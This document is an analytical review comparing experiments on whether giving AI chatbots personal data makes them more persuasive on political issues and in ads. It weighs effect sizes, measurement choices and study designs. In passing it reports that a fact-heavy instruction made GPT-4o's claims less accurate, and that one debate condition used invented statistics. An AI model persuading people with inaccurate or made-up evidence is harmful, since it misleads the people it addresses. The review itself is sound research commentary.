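Researchers who pool studies often use a standardized scale such as Hedges' *g*. Hölbling and colleagues had to calculate it for all seven studies in their meta-analysis because none had reported it. On that scale, the 0.36-point lead over humans is about 0.3, since changes in agreement had a standard deviation (a measure of spread) of roughly 1.2 points. But the result depends on how much participants' scores vary. A shift of 6 percentage points would look twice as large if the scores were half as spread out.

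### Relative and absolute gains

A phrase like "41% more persuasive" can be just as hard to interpret as an odds ratio, because the same improvement is a larger percentage of a weaker baseline. In the large British study, Hackenburg and colleagues found that conversations with an AI were 41% more persuasive than a written message from it, a difference of 2.94 points. The written message had an effect of about 7 points. If its effect had been 10 points, the same difference would have been a 29% increase, and if it had been one point, a 294% increase.

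The 0.43-point gain from personalization in the same study would also sound larger if the AI were less persuasive overall. If the AI had moved people by one point instead of 9.4, that gain would have made it "43% more persuasive". The absolute gain in points is more useful to someone deciding whether personal data matters, because it shows how much further personalization moved opinions, regardless of how persuasive the AI already was.

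The GPT-4 debates had no control group, so we can't calculate a relative figure of this kind from them. Using the average change in agreement instead would mean dividing by a negative number.

### What remains on a common scale

When both studies compare an AI that has personal data with one that doesn't, and report the difference in points, the gain is about 6 points in the GPT-4 debates and 0.43 points in the British study, a 14-fold difference. Even the lower limit of 3.5 points from the raw averages is eight times the British gain. The figures 81.2% and 0.43 points differ nearly 190-fold mostly because they use different comparisons and units.

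Converting in the other direction also shows that the studies disagree, though much less than the published figures suggest. A gain of 0.43 percentage points is about 0.017 points on a 1-to-5 scale, which corresponds to roughly 3% higher odds in the debate study, compared with the 49% higher odds that the debates produced. No choice of scale removes the rest of the gap, so it must come from chance or from other differences between the experiments.

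## Do ratings of a message measure persuasion?

The GPT-4 debates and the large British study both recorded people's own opinions before and after they talked to an AI, so the type of outcome measured can't explain the gap between their results. But in several of the experiments most favourable to tailoring, people saw advertisements or speeches and said which they preferred or how persuasive each one seemed. Those experiments didn't measure whether anyone's opinion changed.

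Suppose a woman reads two appeals for a carbon tax, one about jobs and one about nature. Researchers could ask which she prefers, or ask her to rate the jobs appeal from 1 to 7 for persuasiveness. They could ask how much she supports the tax and compare her answer with those of people who read nothing. They could also give her some money and see how much of it she donates to a campaign for the tax. She might prefer the jobs appeal, rate it 6 because it is well written, support the tax as much as before, and keep the money. Her preference and her rating would count as successes for the jobs appeal, though it had not persuaded her.

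### Preferring one ad to another

Matz and colleagues' *The potential of generative AI for personalized persuasion at scale* reports seven experiments with 1,788 participants in total. The findings are early, since the ads and speeches came from GPT-3 and GPT-3.5, which are several generations old.

In Study 1a, GPT-3 wrote pairs of iPhone ads for opposite personality types. One prompt was for an ad aimed at someone "extraverted and enthusiastic" and another at someone "reserved and quiet". Other pairs covered openness to experience (roughly, curiosity and interest in new things), conscientiousness and agreeableness. Participants rated their preference on 11-point scales with one ad at each end, then filled in a personality questionnaire. Study 1b repeated this with more people, some of whom learned that an AI had written the ads. Part of Study 2 used the same method for Nike sneakers.

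The researchers then calculated how well each trait predicted a preference for the matching ad. A coefficient of 0.30 means that when the trait rises by one standard deviation, the preference rises by 0.30 standard deviations.

| Trait | Study 1a, iPhone (120 people) | Study 1b, iPhone (471 people) | Study 2, sneakers (192 people) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Openness | 0.36 (0.16 to 0.56) | 0.16 (0.06 to 0.25) | 0.19 (0.04 to 0.34) |
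| Conscientiousness | 0.29 (0.05 to 0.53) | 0.20 (0.09 to 0.31) | 0.08 (−0.12 to 0.28) |
| Extraversion | 0.40 (0.16 to 0.63) | 0.29 (0.18 to 0.39) | 0.19 (0.01 to 0.37) |
| Agreeableness | −0.17 (−0.40 to 0.06) | 0.00 (−0.11 to 0.14) | 0.00 (−0.18 to 0.17) |

All three positive coefficients from Study 1a were smaller in Study 1b, and the one for openness fell by more than half. Study 1b had about four times as many participants, so its estimates deserve more weight. It found a modest coefficient of 0.29 for extraversion. If we treat that as a simple correlation between two normally distributed variables, about 59% of people with above-average extraversion would lean toward the extravert ad more than the average participant does, compared with 50% if there were no relationship.

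The design favours a positive result because it compares the matching ad with one written for the opposite type of person. Tailoring can then look useful even when one ad is best for everyone, as with the mismatched carbon-tax messages. Suppose the scale runs from 1 for the introvert ad to 11 for the extravert ad, and introverts average 7 while extraverts average 9. Extraversion predicts preference, but both groups prefer the extravert ad. Preferring an ad also doesn't mean wanting the product, since someone who doesn't want a new phone can still prefer one iPhone ad to the other.

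Matz and colleagues used a two-ended scale because people asked how much an ad changed their opinion may answer an easier question, such as how much they like iPhones. Comparing two ads for the same phone removes their liking for the phone from the answer. This is a good argument against asking people to report their own persuasion, but a weaker one against measuring attitudes in a randomized experiment, because random assignment already makes iPhone lovers about equally common in every group.

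The rest of Study 2 gave mixed results. Matching exercise messages to whether people focus on achieving gains or avoiding losses had no detectable advantage (coefficient 0.12, interval −0.03 to 0.27). Participants also had to divide all 100 points among five speeches for climate action, each written for a different moral value, even if none of the speeches appealed to them. People who cared more about loyalty, fairness or authority gave more points to the matching speech, but there was no detectable effect for care or purity.

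### Rating one message at a time

In Study 3a, 192 people saw four iPhone ads one after another. They rated each ad for persuasiveness and for how much it had increased their interest in the phone, and said how much they would pay, up to $1,000. More extraverted people gave the extravert ad higher ratings, with a coefficient of 0.35, and each standard deviation of extraversion added $33 to what they would pay. For openness, the coefficient for ratings was 0.24, and the $19 increase in what people would pay was not statistically significant (P = 0.085).

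For each ad, Matz and colleagues analysed only the part of a person's answer that their answers to the other ads did not predict. This adjusted for generous raters and rich participants. It also meant that each ad was still compared with the ads written for other traits, even though people no longer judged them side by side.

Study 3b similarly asked people how much they would donate, up to $100, to politicians using the climate speeches. With each standard deviation of liberalism, the amount people would give to politicians using liberal-leaning speeches rose by about $2 relative to the amount for those using conservative-leaning ones. Nobody in either study spent or donated any money.

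Study 3c was a stricter, preregistered test. Each of the 320 participants saw only one of two iPhone ads and one of two climate speeches, so they could not compare a matching message with a mismatched one. Matching still improved the ratings, with coefficients of 0.25 for the iPhone and 0.23 for the speeches. The coefficients for willingness to pay or donate were 0.04 and 0.08, and neither was distinguishable from zero.

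The intervals for those two results reach 0.27 and 0.30, so the effect on spending in Study 3c could be as large as the effect on ratings. Matz and colleagues suggest that finding such effects takes larger samples or repeated exposure, partly because people differ so much in what they would spend anyway. For example, extraverts offered more for the iPhone whichever ad they saw. Measured by ratings, the study had two clear successes, but the amounts of money gave no clear evidence of any.

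### Personalized ads against generic ones

Only Study 4 compared personalized ads with generic ones. Its analysis included 297 people who had taken the researchers' personality questionnaire six to nine months earlier. ChatGPT wrote each person an ad for a weekend in Rome and another for Nike sneakers, based on whichever of three traits was furthest from average for that person. For each product, everyone saw both the personalized ad and a generic one, in random order. The first column of gains in this table compares people who saw a personalized ad first with people who saw a generic ad first. The second compares each person's answers to the two ads.

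| Product and outcome | Gain from first ads | Gain within the same person |
|---|---|---|
| Rome, rating from 1 to 7 | 0.43 (P = 0.008) | 0.24 (P = 0.007) |
| Rome, willingness to pay up to $2,000 | $117 (P = 0.037) | $58 (P = 0.001) |
| Sneakers, rating from 1 to 7 | 0.17 (P = 0.32) | 0.11 (P = 0.16) |
| Sneakers, willingness to pay up to $150 | $5.28 (P = 0.15) | $1.85 (P = 0.09) |

The $117 effect is probably the best evidence for tailoring in this set of experiments. It comes from comparing a tailored AI ad with a generic AI ad, random assignment decided which ad people saw first, and the outcome is about the trip rather than the ad. But the estimate is imprecise, with an interval from just above zero to about $230, and tailoring produced no detectable gain for the sneakers.

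The personalized ads may also have been better ads for reasons unrelated to personality. In the examples Matz and colleagues print, the generic Rome ad has about 70 words, while the three personalized ones have about 95 to 120 and suggest more things to do. If those examples are typical, some of the gain could come from the extra detail. Showing some people an ad written for somebody else, alongside the generic ads, would have helped separate the effect of matching personality from the effect of a better ad.

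Of the 33 effects the researchers tested across all seven experiments, 30 were in the expected direction and 20 were statistically significant. Most of the 33 are differences between a matching message and a mismatched one, and none is a measured change of opinion on a political issue. These results therefore conflict less with Hackenburg and Margetts's null result than they might appear to.

### Political ads and personality

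Simchon and colleagues focused on openness in four British studies. They first took ten real political ads from Facebook and used a language model to estimate how much each would appeal to people high in openness. Participants rated every ad from 1 to 5 on six questions about its persuasiveness, then completed a questionnaire on their own openness. In the two later studies, GPT-3 and ChatGPT rewrote each ad in two versions, one for people high in openness and one for people low in it, and participants saw a randomly chosen version of each ad.

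The researchers measured the mismatch between a reader *i* and an ad *j* as:

mismatch(*i*, *j*) = |*z*(openness of reader *i*) − *z*(openness of ad *j*)|

Here *z* means that they expressed each score in standard deviations from its average. A mismatch of zero is a perfect fit.

| Ads | Participants | Change in rating for each extra unit of mismatch | P value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real Facebook ads | 440 | −0.07 | below 0.001 |
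| Real Facebook ads, repeated | About 800 | −0.08 | below 0.001 |
| GPT-3 rewrites | About 800 | −0.01 | 0.057 |
| ChatGPT rewrites | About 800 | −0.03 | below 0.001 |

The AI-written ads gained less from a good match than the real ones did. For ChatGPT's ads, each unit of mismatch lowered the rating by 0.03 points on a scale that spans four points, less than 1% of its range. GPT-3 may have done worse because it barely followed the instructions. Across everything it wrote, the average difference in estimated openness between its two versions was only 0.07 standard deviations, compared with 0.51 for ChatGPT. Simchon and colleagues call the effects small but argue that they could still matter in a close election. That argument depends on counting a rating above the scale's midpoint as a persuaded voter, as their simulation did.

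The same group later tested whether warnings would weaken the effect (Carrella, Simchon and colleagues, 2025, *Warning people that they are being microtargeted fails to eliminate persuasive advantage*). They selected people from the top and bottom 30% on openness and showed them real Facebook ads that either fitted their personality or did not. Without a warning, the fitting ads scored 0.21, 0.15 and 0.17 points higher on a five-point scale in three studies of 432 to 669 participants. This is good evidence that the difference in ratings is real. But the ads were not AI-written, the comparison was again with mismatched ads, and choosing people with extreme openness scores makes the mismatches larger than in the general public.

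### An ad for a phone that does not exist

*LLM-Generated Ads* (Meguellati, Civelli and colleagues, 2025) also relied on ratings and preferences. In its first study, 400 Americans each saw one of four one-line ads for an invented "Xphone". GPT-3.5 wrote one for people high in openness and one for people high in neuroticism (a tendency to worry), and humans wrote the other two. Participants used five-point scales to rate the product and how likely they were to buy it or look for more information. For each ad, the researchers compared readers who had the targeted trait with readers who did not.

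| AI-written ad and outcome | Readers with the trait | Other readers | P value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Openness, product rating | 4.14 | 3.71 | 0.02 |
| Openness, intention to buy | 4.14 | 3.69 | 0.02 |
| Openness, interest in learning more | 4.33 | 3.73 | 0.01 |
| Neuroticism, product rating | 3.84 | 4.00 | 0.33 |
| Neuroticism, intention to buy | 3.77 | 4.15 | 0.27 |
| Neuroticism, interest in learning more | 3.97 | 4.29 | 0.27 |

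The apparently large gains for openness, at 11% to 15% of the scale's range, may not come from tailoring, because this design compares different people who read the same ad. Curious people might be keener on a new phone whatever the ad said. Perhaps worriers are more cautious about buying one, which would fit their scores in the second half of the table, which were lower, but not detectably so. The study had no generic ad to show how either group would have responded without tailoring.

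When participants later saw all four ads together and picked a favourite, about 58% chose one of the two written for openness. These ads may simply have been better for most people. AI-written ads got 51.1% of the choices and human-written ones 48.9%, which is no real difference.

Meguellati and colleagues used newer models, including GPT-5, in a second study with 800 people, and 59.1% of participants preferred the AI-written ad to the human-written one. Those ads appealed to things like expert authority or popularity and used no information about the reader. The article dates from December 2025, but its evidence on personalization comes from a much older model, and the researchers published a first version in 2024.

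### Do better-rated messages change more minds?

Simchon and colleagues defend the use of ratings by citing a correlation of 0.41 between rated persuasiveness and attitudes or intentions. The figure comes from a meta-analysis, *The relationship between the perceived and actual effectiveness of persuasive messages*, which pooled 40 results and corrected for measurement error. People who rate a message as more persuasive tend to have attitudes more favourable to its cause. Critics, whose objection Carrella and colleagues summarize, reply that a correlation between people does not show which of two messages persuades better.

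| Readers | Rating of polished appeal | Shift in support | Rating of plain appeal | Shift in support |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Receptive half | 6 | 5 points | 5 | 7 points |
| Sceptical half | 3 | 1 point | 2 | 3 points |
| Average | 4.5 | 3 points | 3.5 | 5 points |

For each appeal, the people who rate it higher also change their opinions more. Across all four combinations of reader and appeal, the correlation is about 0.7, well above 0.41. Yet the polished appeal gets better ratings and changes opinions less. The personalization gain is also a difference between messages, so we can't use the correlation of 0.41 to determine whether a tailored message that people rate more highly will also change their opinions more.

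To test directly whether ratings measure persuasion, researchers need pairs of messages with both ratings and measured effects. Daniel O'Keefe, a communication researcher, reviewed 151 such pairs in 2018. The higher-rated message was more effective in 58% of them, which he found was not significantly different from chance.

Some evidence suggests that ratings do predict persuasion. *Does perceived message effectiveness cause persuasion or vice versa?* modeled two data sets, each with about 200 people, and found a better fit for the idea that judging a message effective leads to persuasion than for the reverse. But both data sets recorded people's answers at a single point in time, which makes it hard to tell which came first. A randomized trial by Ma, Gottfredson and colleagues (2024), *Examining the longitudinal relationship between perceived and actual message effectiveness*, is more relevant.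 As Carrella and colleagues describe it, anti-vaping ads that seemed more persuasive at the start left people less susceptible to vaping much later. Carrella and colleagues also note that their own scale includes questions about liking an ad and wanting to click on it, which may make it a better guide than a rating of persuasiveness alone.

Ratings may well distinguish a good health campaign from a poor one, but the differences between a tailored message and a decent generic one are likely to be subtler. A tailored message could also earn a higher rating just because its style suits the reader. Hölbling and colleagues warn that ratings may overestimate persuasion, partly because people give answers they think will look good. For their meta-analysis, they therefore used the outcome from each study that was closest to an actual change in belief or behaviour.

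Attitudes and intentions seem to predict behaviour much better than ratings predict attitudes. *Persuasive Message Pretesting Using Non-Behavioral Outcomes* compared results from 317 studies and found that the relative effectiveness of different messages was very similar whether it was measured by attitudes, intentions or behaviour. Willingness to pay in Study 4 is therefore stronger evidence than the ratings reported with it. The evidence from real donations is mixed, as Caffier and colleagues found that personalized appeals did better than generic ones in one study but not in the other.

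Experiments that measure both ratings and attitudes show how much the two can differ. In *Sensed but Not Told* (Wei, Qu and colleagues, 2026), 24 people wearing virtual-reality headsets each had four conversations with GPT-4 Turbo, which argued against their opinions. In half the conversations, the model received data on the person's heart rate and pupil size, along with instructions to adapt its tone. Before participants knew about this, they rated the chatbot with the data 1.42 points more persuasive on a seven-point scale. After the researchers told them, the difference was 0.33 points.

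Across all the conversations, participants' opinions shifted an extra 0.57 points toward the chatbot's side when the model had the data and instructions, with an interval from 0.06 to 1.07. Wei and colleagues found no evidence that this difference changed after the disclosure, though with so few participants they could easily have missed a change. The ratings were lower after the disclosure, but because it always came halfway through, tiredness or practice might explain that. Someone who had only the later ratings would have concluded that the data made little difference, even though the model that had it may still have been changing people's minds.

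## Does personalization add more in a conversation than in a single message?

Personal data added about 6 percentage points in the GPT-4 debates, where people exchanged arguments with the AI. Neither Hackenburg and Margetts nor Argyle and colleagues found a detectable gain when people read a single message. Conversation might explain the difference, since it gives an AI more chances to use the data.

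An AI that writes one message about the carbon tax can use a woman's age and politics only when it decides what to put in that message. In a conversation, it can also use them to guess what lies behind a vague objection, pick an example she will recognize, or choose a second argument when the first one fails. If this matters, the personalization gain should be larger in conversations than in messages. A direct test needs four groups of people:

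extra gain in conversation = (conversation with data − conversation without data) − (message with data − message without data)

An experiment that uses only conversations or only single messages can measure the effect of personalization in that format alone. Comparing its result with one from a different experiment would mix the effect of the format with the effects of different topics, models and participants.

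Even without a direct test, conversation looks unlikely to be the main reason the studies disagree. The large British study and the GPT-4 debates both used conversations, yet the British study found a gain of only 0.43 points, so the format can't account for the gap between their results. Conversation may still affect the size of the gain.

### How much more a conversation persuades

Hackenburg and colleagues ran three studies between December 2024 and May 2025, covering 707 political issues and 19 models. The studies included 42,357 people, some of whom took part more than once, for a total of 76,977 participations. In Studies 1 and 3, about one in twenty participants read a 200-word persuasive message from the AI instead of talking to it.

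| Study and model | Effect of the written message | Lead of the conversation (95% confidence interval) |
|---|---|---|
| Study 1, GPT-4o | 6.1 points | 2.94 points (1.45 to 4.43) |
| Study 3, GPT-4.5 | 6.9 points | 3.60 points (2.55 to 4.65) |

With the written message at 6.1 points, GPT-4o's lead works out at 48%, rather than the 41% that the researchers report.

Several things could explain these leads. The conversations averaged seven turns and nine minutes, so people saw more arguments than fit in a 200-word message, and the AI could answer their objections. The AI also followed one of eight persuasion strategies in the conversations, but none in the written messages. The strategies probably explain little of the lead, because their average effect was within about a third of a point of the effect of simply telling the AI to be persuasive.

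The conversation's lead may also be short-lived. When the researchers contacted people from Study 1 again a month later, the conversation still had an effect of 3.17 points and the written message 3.00. That difference could be off by nearly two points in either direction, but the conversation had clearly lost more of its effect than the message.

Half the people in each format had a personalized AI and half did not, so none of this measures the gain from personalization. To measure that gain, the researchers compared the two halves of the conversation group.

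### Three ways to personalize a conversation

Before talking to the AI, each participant rated their support for a policy and wrote down their reasons. In Study 1, the researchers personalized the AI by adding the participant's rating and reasons to its instructions. For example, if a man had rated his support for the carbon tax at 30 and written about his heating bills, the AI could use both facts from its first message onward.

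In Study 2, the researchers also tried fine-tuning, which means training a model further on chosen examples. They took the conversations from Study 1 and removed those with models that were less persuasive, on average, than GPT-4o's written message. For each remaining conversation, they predicted the participant's final attitude from their starting attitude, the issue and their personal characteristics. They kept the quarter in which participants' attitudes moved furthest beyond the prediction, and trained open models to imitate about 9,300 of them. Roughly half of these examples included the participant's personal information.

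This kind of fine-tuning teaches a model to copy conversations that went well, whether or not the personal information helped. Some conversations may have gone well only because the participant was in a receptive mood.

Studies 2 and 3 added a reward model, a second AI that scores possible replies. The researchers trained a version of GPT-4o on 56,283 conversations to predict, from the conversation so far, how much the person would have changed their mind by the end. Each time a participant wrote something, the persuading AI drafted 12 replies in Study 2 or 20 in Study 3, and the participant saw only the one the reward model scored highest. In the personalized half of these conversations, the reward model also used the person's opinion, their reasons and nine further details, such as age, party and trust in AI.

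The reward model comes closest to the ideal of choosing the best message for each person. But the gain from choosing depends on how much the options differ, and here a single model wrote all of them using the same strategy. If some people respond best to stories and others to statistics, a reward model that can choose only among 12 stories can't use that difference.

| Study | Models | Extra persuasion training | Personalization gain in points (95% confidence interval) |
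|---|---|---|---|
| 1, first conversation | Open | None | 0.06 (−0.54 to 0.66) |
| 1, first conversation | Developer-trained | None | −0.06 (−0.77 to 0.65) |
| 1, second conversation | GPT-4o | None | 0.62 (0.23 to 1.01) |
| 2 | Open | None | 0.25 (−0.43 to 0.93) |
| 2 | Open | Fine-tuning | 0.02 (−0.81 to 0.85) |
| 2 | Open | Reward model | 0.89 (0.02 to 1.77) |
| 2 | Open | Both | 0.94 (0.06 to 1.81) |
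| 2 | Developer-trained | None | −0.20 (−1.55 to 1.16) |
| 2 | Developer-trained | Reward model | 0.78 (−0.60 to 2.17) |
| 3 | Developer-trained | None | 0.77 (0.12 to 1.42) |
| 3 | Developer-trained | Reward model | 0.35 (−0.32 to 1.01) |

"Open" here means models that the researchers themselves trained to hold ordinary conversations. The developer-trained models, such as GPT-4.5 and Grok-3, could do this without further training.

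The 0.43 is a weighted average of these eleven estimates, with more weight on the more precise ones. None of the estimates exceeds one point, but several of the intervals extend above that, and the widest reaches 2.17.

The eleven estimates vary no more than we would expect by chance, so their spread is not good evidence that some methods work and others don't. Cochran's *Q*, a standard measure of disagreement between estimates, is about 10, the value expected when eleven estimates differ only by chance. The four estimates that involve a reward model average 0.67 points, and the other seven average 0.36. An advantage for the reward model is plausible, but the difference is too uncertain to rely on.

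Dropouts don't seem to have distorted the result. In Study 3, 3.6% of people left after a personalized conversation without giving a final opinion, compared with 3.0% after a generic one. When Hackenburg and colleagues assumed that nobody who left had changed their mind, the average gain was 0.41 points instead of 0.43. The gain and its interval are the same in the July 2025 preprint and the later manuscript.

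### Larger gains without personal data

Several other changes to the AI made more difference than personal data did.

| Change to the AI | Added persuasion in points (95% confidence interval) |
|---|---|
| March 2025 version of GPT-4o instead of the August 2024 version | 3.50 (2.91 to 4.09) |
| Reward model, with open models | 2.32 (1.89 to 2.75) |
| Instruction to use facts and evidence, instead of a basic instruction | 2.29 (1.84 to 2.75) |
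| Ten times as much computing in the model's initial training | 1.59 (1.07 to 2.13) |
| Reward model, with developer-trained models | 0.63 (0.21 to 1.05) |
| Personal data | 0.43 (0.22 to 0.64) |
| Fine-tuning on persuasive conversations, with open models | 0.26 (−0.17 to 0.69) |

Instructing the model to use facts and evidence increased its persuasiveness about five times as much as giving it personal data, and the instruction requires no knowledge of the reader. However, it made some models less accurate. When the newer GPT-4o had this instruction, a fact-checking model rated 62% of its claims as accurate, compared with 78% under other instructions.

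Across the eight strategies, each additional factual claim in a conversation was associated with about 0.30 points more persuasion. If that relationship is causal, an AI could match the average gain from personal data by making one or two more claims per conversation.

With open models, the reward model's effect combines tailoring to the conversation with tailoring to personal data. The reward model added 2.32 points on average across conversations with and without the data. Giving it the data added a bit less than one point. Most of its benefit therefore came from choosing good replies to what people had just written, or simply from choosing better arguments, neither of which required survey answers.

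### A conversation that did not beat a message

Argyle and colleagues expected both tailoring and conversation to make AI more persuasive. In two studies in May 2024, they had GPT-4 try to move Americans away from their existing opinions, on immigration in one study and school education in the other. They predicted that a generic message would persuade least, then a tailored message, then a six-turn conversation in which the AI argued its case, and that a six-turn "motivational interview" would persuade most. In the interview, the AI asked questions that helped people find their own reasons to change their minds, and gave no arguments of its own.

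The results did not follow this order. The generic message, the tailored message and the direct conversation had effects of similar size. The motivational interview often had the weakest effect, and it had no detectable effect on views on immigration. Each study had a little over 300 people per condition. Argyle and colleagues estimated afterwards that they could reliably detect differences larger than about 1.5 points.

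They should therefore have detected it if conversations were 3 points more persuasive than messages, as in the British study. They may not have found this difference because they deliberately kept their conversations short. The treatments took from seconds to a few minutes, compared with an average of nine minutes in the British study. The researchers also told GPT-4 to imitate the way ordinary citizens try to persuade each other. A model's summaries of the main argument in each text were much the same for conversations as for messages. A conversation may be more persuasive mainly when the AI uses the extra time to say more.

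The experiment can't measure the personalization gain in a conversation, because GPT-4 received people's background information in both kinds of persuasive conversation. No group talked to a persuasive AI that lacked the data. A comparison of the direct conversation with the generic message changes two things at once:

conversation with data − generic message = effect of switching to a conversation + personalization gain in a conversation

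This total was close to zero, so personalization could have added 6 points only if a conversation without personal data moved people about 6 points less than the generic message did. Since the successful treatments moved people by only 2.5 to 4 points, such a conversation would have pushed people away from the AI's position. That seems unlikely, so the experiment is modest evidence against a gain as large as the one in the GPT-4 debates.

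### What a generic AI learns as it talks

Comparing a personalized AI with a generic one is more complicated in a conversation, because the generic AI starts with no information about the person but can pick it up from what they write. If a man replies that he can't afford higher heating bills, both AIs can tailor their next message to that worry, although the generic one still counts as "not personalized" in the experiment.

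This hidden personalization could make the measured gain much smaller than the value of tailoring. In a hypothetical seven-turn conversation, knowing about the man's heating bills might add 4 points of persuasion if the AI used that fact throughout, with each turn contributing equally. The AI with survey data uses it from the start, while the generic AI learns it from his first reply and misses only one turn. The experiment would then find a gain of 4/7, or about 0.6 points, even though tailoring to his worries added 4.

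In a single message, a generic AI can't learn anything about the reader, so the same survey data would add the full 4 points. Hidden personalization could therefore make personal data add less in a conversation than in a single message, the opposite of the original hypothesis.

The problem is probably serious in the British study, which gave the AI each person's opinion and their reasons for it. People would tell an AI the same things if it asked about the carbon tax. In Study 1, the AI had no other personal information, so personalization may have done little more than provide this information sooner. The generic reward model also used the whole conversation to choose each reply.

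The small gain is therefore weaker evidence about how people differ than it seems. Hackenburg and colleagues argue that it supports theories in which people respond to messages in much the same way. But the gain could also be small because people respond quite differently and the generic AI quickly adapted to each of them. The finding is stronger evidence on the practical question of how much survey data adds for someone who already has a capable chatbot.

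Single messages leave no room for hidden personalization, so they can help check how large a benefit it might conceal in conversations. Hackenburg and Margetts's result implies an interval of about −3.6 to 0.9 points for the gain from personalization. Argyle and colleagues found no clear difference between tailored and generic messages. If knowing people's age, party and similar attributes made an AI several points more persuasive when it couldn't learn anything else, these experiments should have shown some sign of it. Hidden personalization is therefore unlikely to conceal a large benefit from this kind of data. It could still conceal a benefit from richer information, such as people's reasons in their own words, which neither experiment gave to the AI that wrote the messages.

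The GPT-4 debates may have allowed less hidden personalization than the British conversations did. Participants argued for a randomly assigned side, so what they wrote did not necessarily reveal their real concerns. A generic GPT-4 would then have had less information about them to use, and personal data could have added more. This might explain part of the gap between 6 points and 0.43, but the message experiments make it hard to attribute most of the gap to this difference.

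Some evidence suggests that learning about a person is not very useful if it replaces making a case. Of the eight strategies in the British study, the two least persuasive both depend heavily on understanding the person. Deep canvassing, in which the AI draws out people's views and listens to them before arguing, scored 1.53 points below the basic instruction. Moral reframing, in which the AI ties its argument to people's moral values, scored 0.78 points below it.

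They also contained few facts. In Study 3, deep canvassing produced 2.4 factual claims per conversation, compared with 4.3 under the basic instruction and 21.8 under the instruction to use facts. At 0.30 points per claim, making about two fewer claims than under the basic instruction would explain a loss of about 0.6 points, but deep canvassing lost 3.5 points in that study. Perhaps the AI asked so many questions that it had little time left to argue. That could also explain the weak motivational interviews in the American experiment.

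These comparisons don't show how much adaptation adds when the number of arguments stays the same. To measure that, an experiment would have to keep the length and information the same while preventing the AI from using what the person wrote. For example, some people could receive replies that the AI had written for someone else with the same opinion. If those replies persuaded almost as well, adaptation would matter little, and the small gain from personal data would be more credible as a measure of personalization's effect.

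### A small debate in which personalization did worse

Timm, Talele and Haimes (2025), in *Tailored Truths*, also tested personalization in debates, using GPT-4o-mini, a small, cheap model. Each of the 33 participants took part in four debates and read two written arguments on different topics, for 198 trials in total. They rated their agreement from 1 to 7 before and after each trial. In the debates, participants argued for their own opinion and wrote first in every round, so the AI always had something to adapt to.

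| Type of trial | Average shift toward the argument, in scale points | Share of people who moved toward it |
|---|---|---|
| Simple debate | 0.78 ± 0.46 | 42.7% |
| Debate with personal data | 0.48 ± 0.47 | 34.0% |
| Debate with invented statistics | 0.82 ± 0.45 | 43.5% |
| Debate with both | 1.15 ± 0.45 | 51.0% |
| Written argument by a human | 0.83 ± 0.46 | 32.1% |
| Written argument by the AI | 0.72 ± 0.46 | 45.9% |

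On a scale that spans six points, the personalized debate shifted people by 0.30 points less than the simple one, or about 5 percentage points. If we treat the two averages as independent, the interval for this difference runs from roughly −16 to +6 percentage points. That range includes a substantial loss as well as the gain of 0.43 percentage points in the British study, and it very nearly includes the 6-point gain in the GPT-4 debates.

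Even the simple debate involved some personalization, because the AI's instructions included the person's initial rating and a short statement of their opinion. In Study 1 of the British experiments, an AI counted as "personalized" if it had nearly the same information. Timm and colleagues counted only the information they added as personalization, which was five background facts, such as profession and education, and scores for five personality traits. An AI with almost the same information can therefore be the personalized version in one experiment and the unpersonalized version in another.

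Timm and colleagues noticed that the personalized AI used much of its roughly 200-word reply to empathize and restate the person's opinion, which left less space for facts. If this is why it did worse, personalization has a drawback that would not show up in a comparison of information alone. An AI that is given a profile and told to use it may use words to show that it understands the person when another argument would have persuaded them more.

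The debate that used both personal data and invented statistics had the best average. One copy of the model suggested how to approach the person, another proposed suitable statistics, and a third wrote the reply. The researchers see the result as a sign that personal data can help when an AI uses it to choose evidence. But this was also the only AI that had the benefit of a private discussion before each reply. Its average was 0.32 points higher than that of the debate with statistics alone. The personalized debate fell short of the simple one by about the same amount. With so few people, chance could easily have produced both differences.

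The simple debate shifted people's views about as much as the AI's written argument did, so the trials don't show a general advantage for conversation either. None of the written arguments used personal data, so the experiment can't show whether personalization adds more in a debate than in a written argument.

### Experiments with both formats

Of the main experiments on opinions about issues, only the large British study included all four groups needed to test the original hypothesis.

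| Study | Message without data | Message with data | Conversation without data | Conversation with data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hackenburg and Margetts | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| Salvi and colleagues | No | No | Yes | Yes |
| Argyle and colleagues | Yes | Yes | No | Yes |
| Timm and colleagues | Yes | No | Only partly, since the AI knew the person's opinion | Yes |
| Hackenburg and colleagues | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |

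Experiments from 2026 also leave the question open. Caffier and colleagues tested short posts and Wei and colleagues tested conversations, but neither tested both. The experiments that compared GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6 with expert humans used much stronger models but did not vary what the AI knew about people.

In Studies 1 and 3 of the British experiments, the researchers randomized whether written messages were personalized, as they did for conversations. But the 0.43-point figure comes only from the conversations, and the researchers did not report a separate gain for the messages. About 1,480 people in Study 1 and 930 in Study 3 read a message, and roughly half of them read a personalized one. If their answers varied as much as those of people who had conversations, the researchers could estimate the gain from personalizing a message to within about 1.3 points.

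That would be too imprecise to detect a gain of 0.43 points in messages, or to tell whether conversation makes a small difference to the gain. It would very probably detect a gain of 3 points or more, which we would expect if personal data were valuable and the generic AI had been compensating for the lack of it during the conversations. Hackenburg and colleagues have published aggregated data and their analysis code, so other researchers may be able to make this comparison without running a new experiment.

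## What does the AI know about the person, and does it use it?

Knowing that a woman is 60 and goes to church helps an AI argue for a carbon tax only if people like her respond best to different arguments from everyone else, the AI knows which arguments those are, and it changes what it writes as a result. When an experiment finds little or no gain from personalization, any of these conditions could have failed, and the attitude ratings alone don't show which.

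### What researchers told the AI

| Kind of data | Examples | How the researchers got it | Who used it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Demographics and politics | Age, education, religion, party | Survey answers | Salvi and colleagues; Hackenburg and Margetts; Argyle and colleagues; Caffier and colleagues |
| Personality and moral values | Extraversion, openness, concern for fairness | Questionnaires | *The potential of generative AI for personalized persuasion at scale*; Simchon and colleagues |
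| Opinion on the issue | A rating and the reasons for it, in the person's own words | Questions just before the conversation | The large British study, which added demographics in some conditions |
| Bodily signals | Heart rate, pupil size | Sensors in a headset, during the conversation | Wei and colleagues |

Participants reported nearly all of this information themselves. Salvi and colleagues point out that AI systems can also infer personal attributes from Facebook likes, social media posts and photographs, but none of these experiments used such profiles.

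The experiments test personalization with unusually accurate data, whereas inferred profiles and old voter files contain mistakes that can lead to mismatched messages. But the experiments also use rather little data. In Kellogg Insight's *Is AI Mastering the Art of Persuasion?*, Jacob Teeny says AI could potentially tailor a message as precisely as a salesperson who had all the information possible about one customer. Six answers to a demographic survey give an AI far less information than that salesperson would have.

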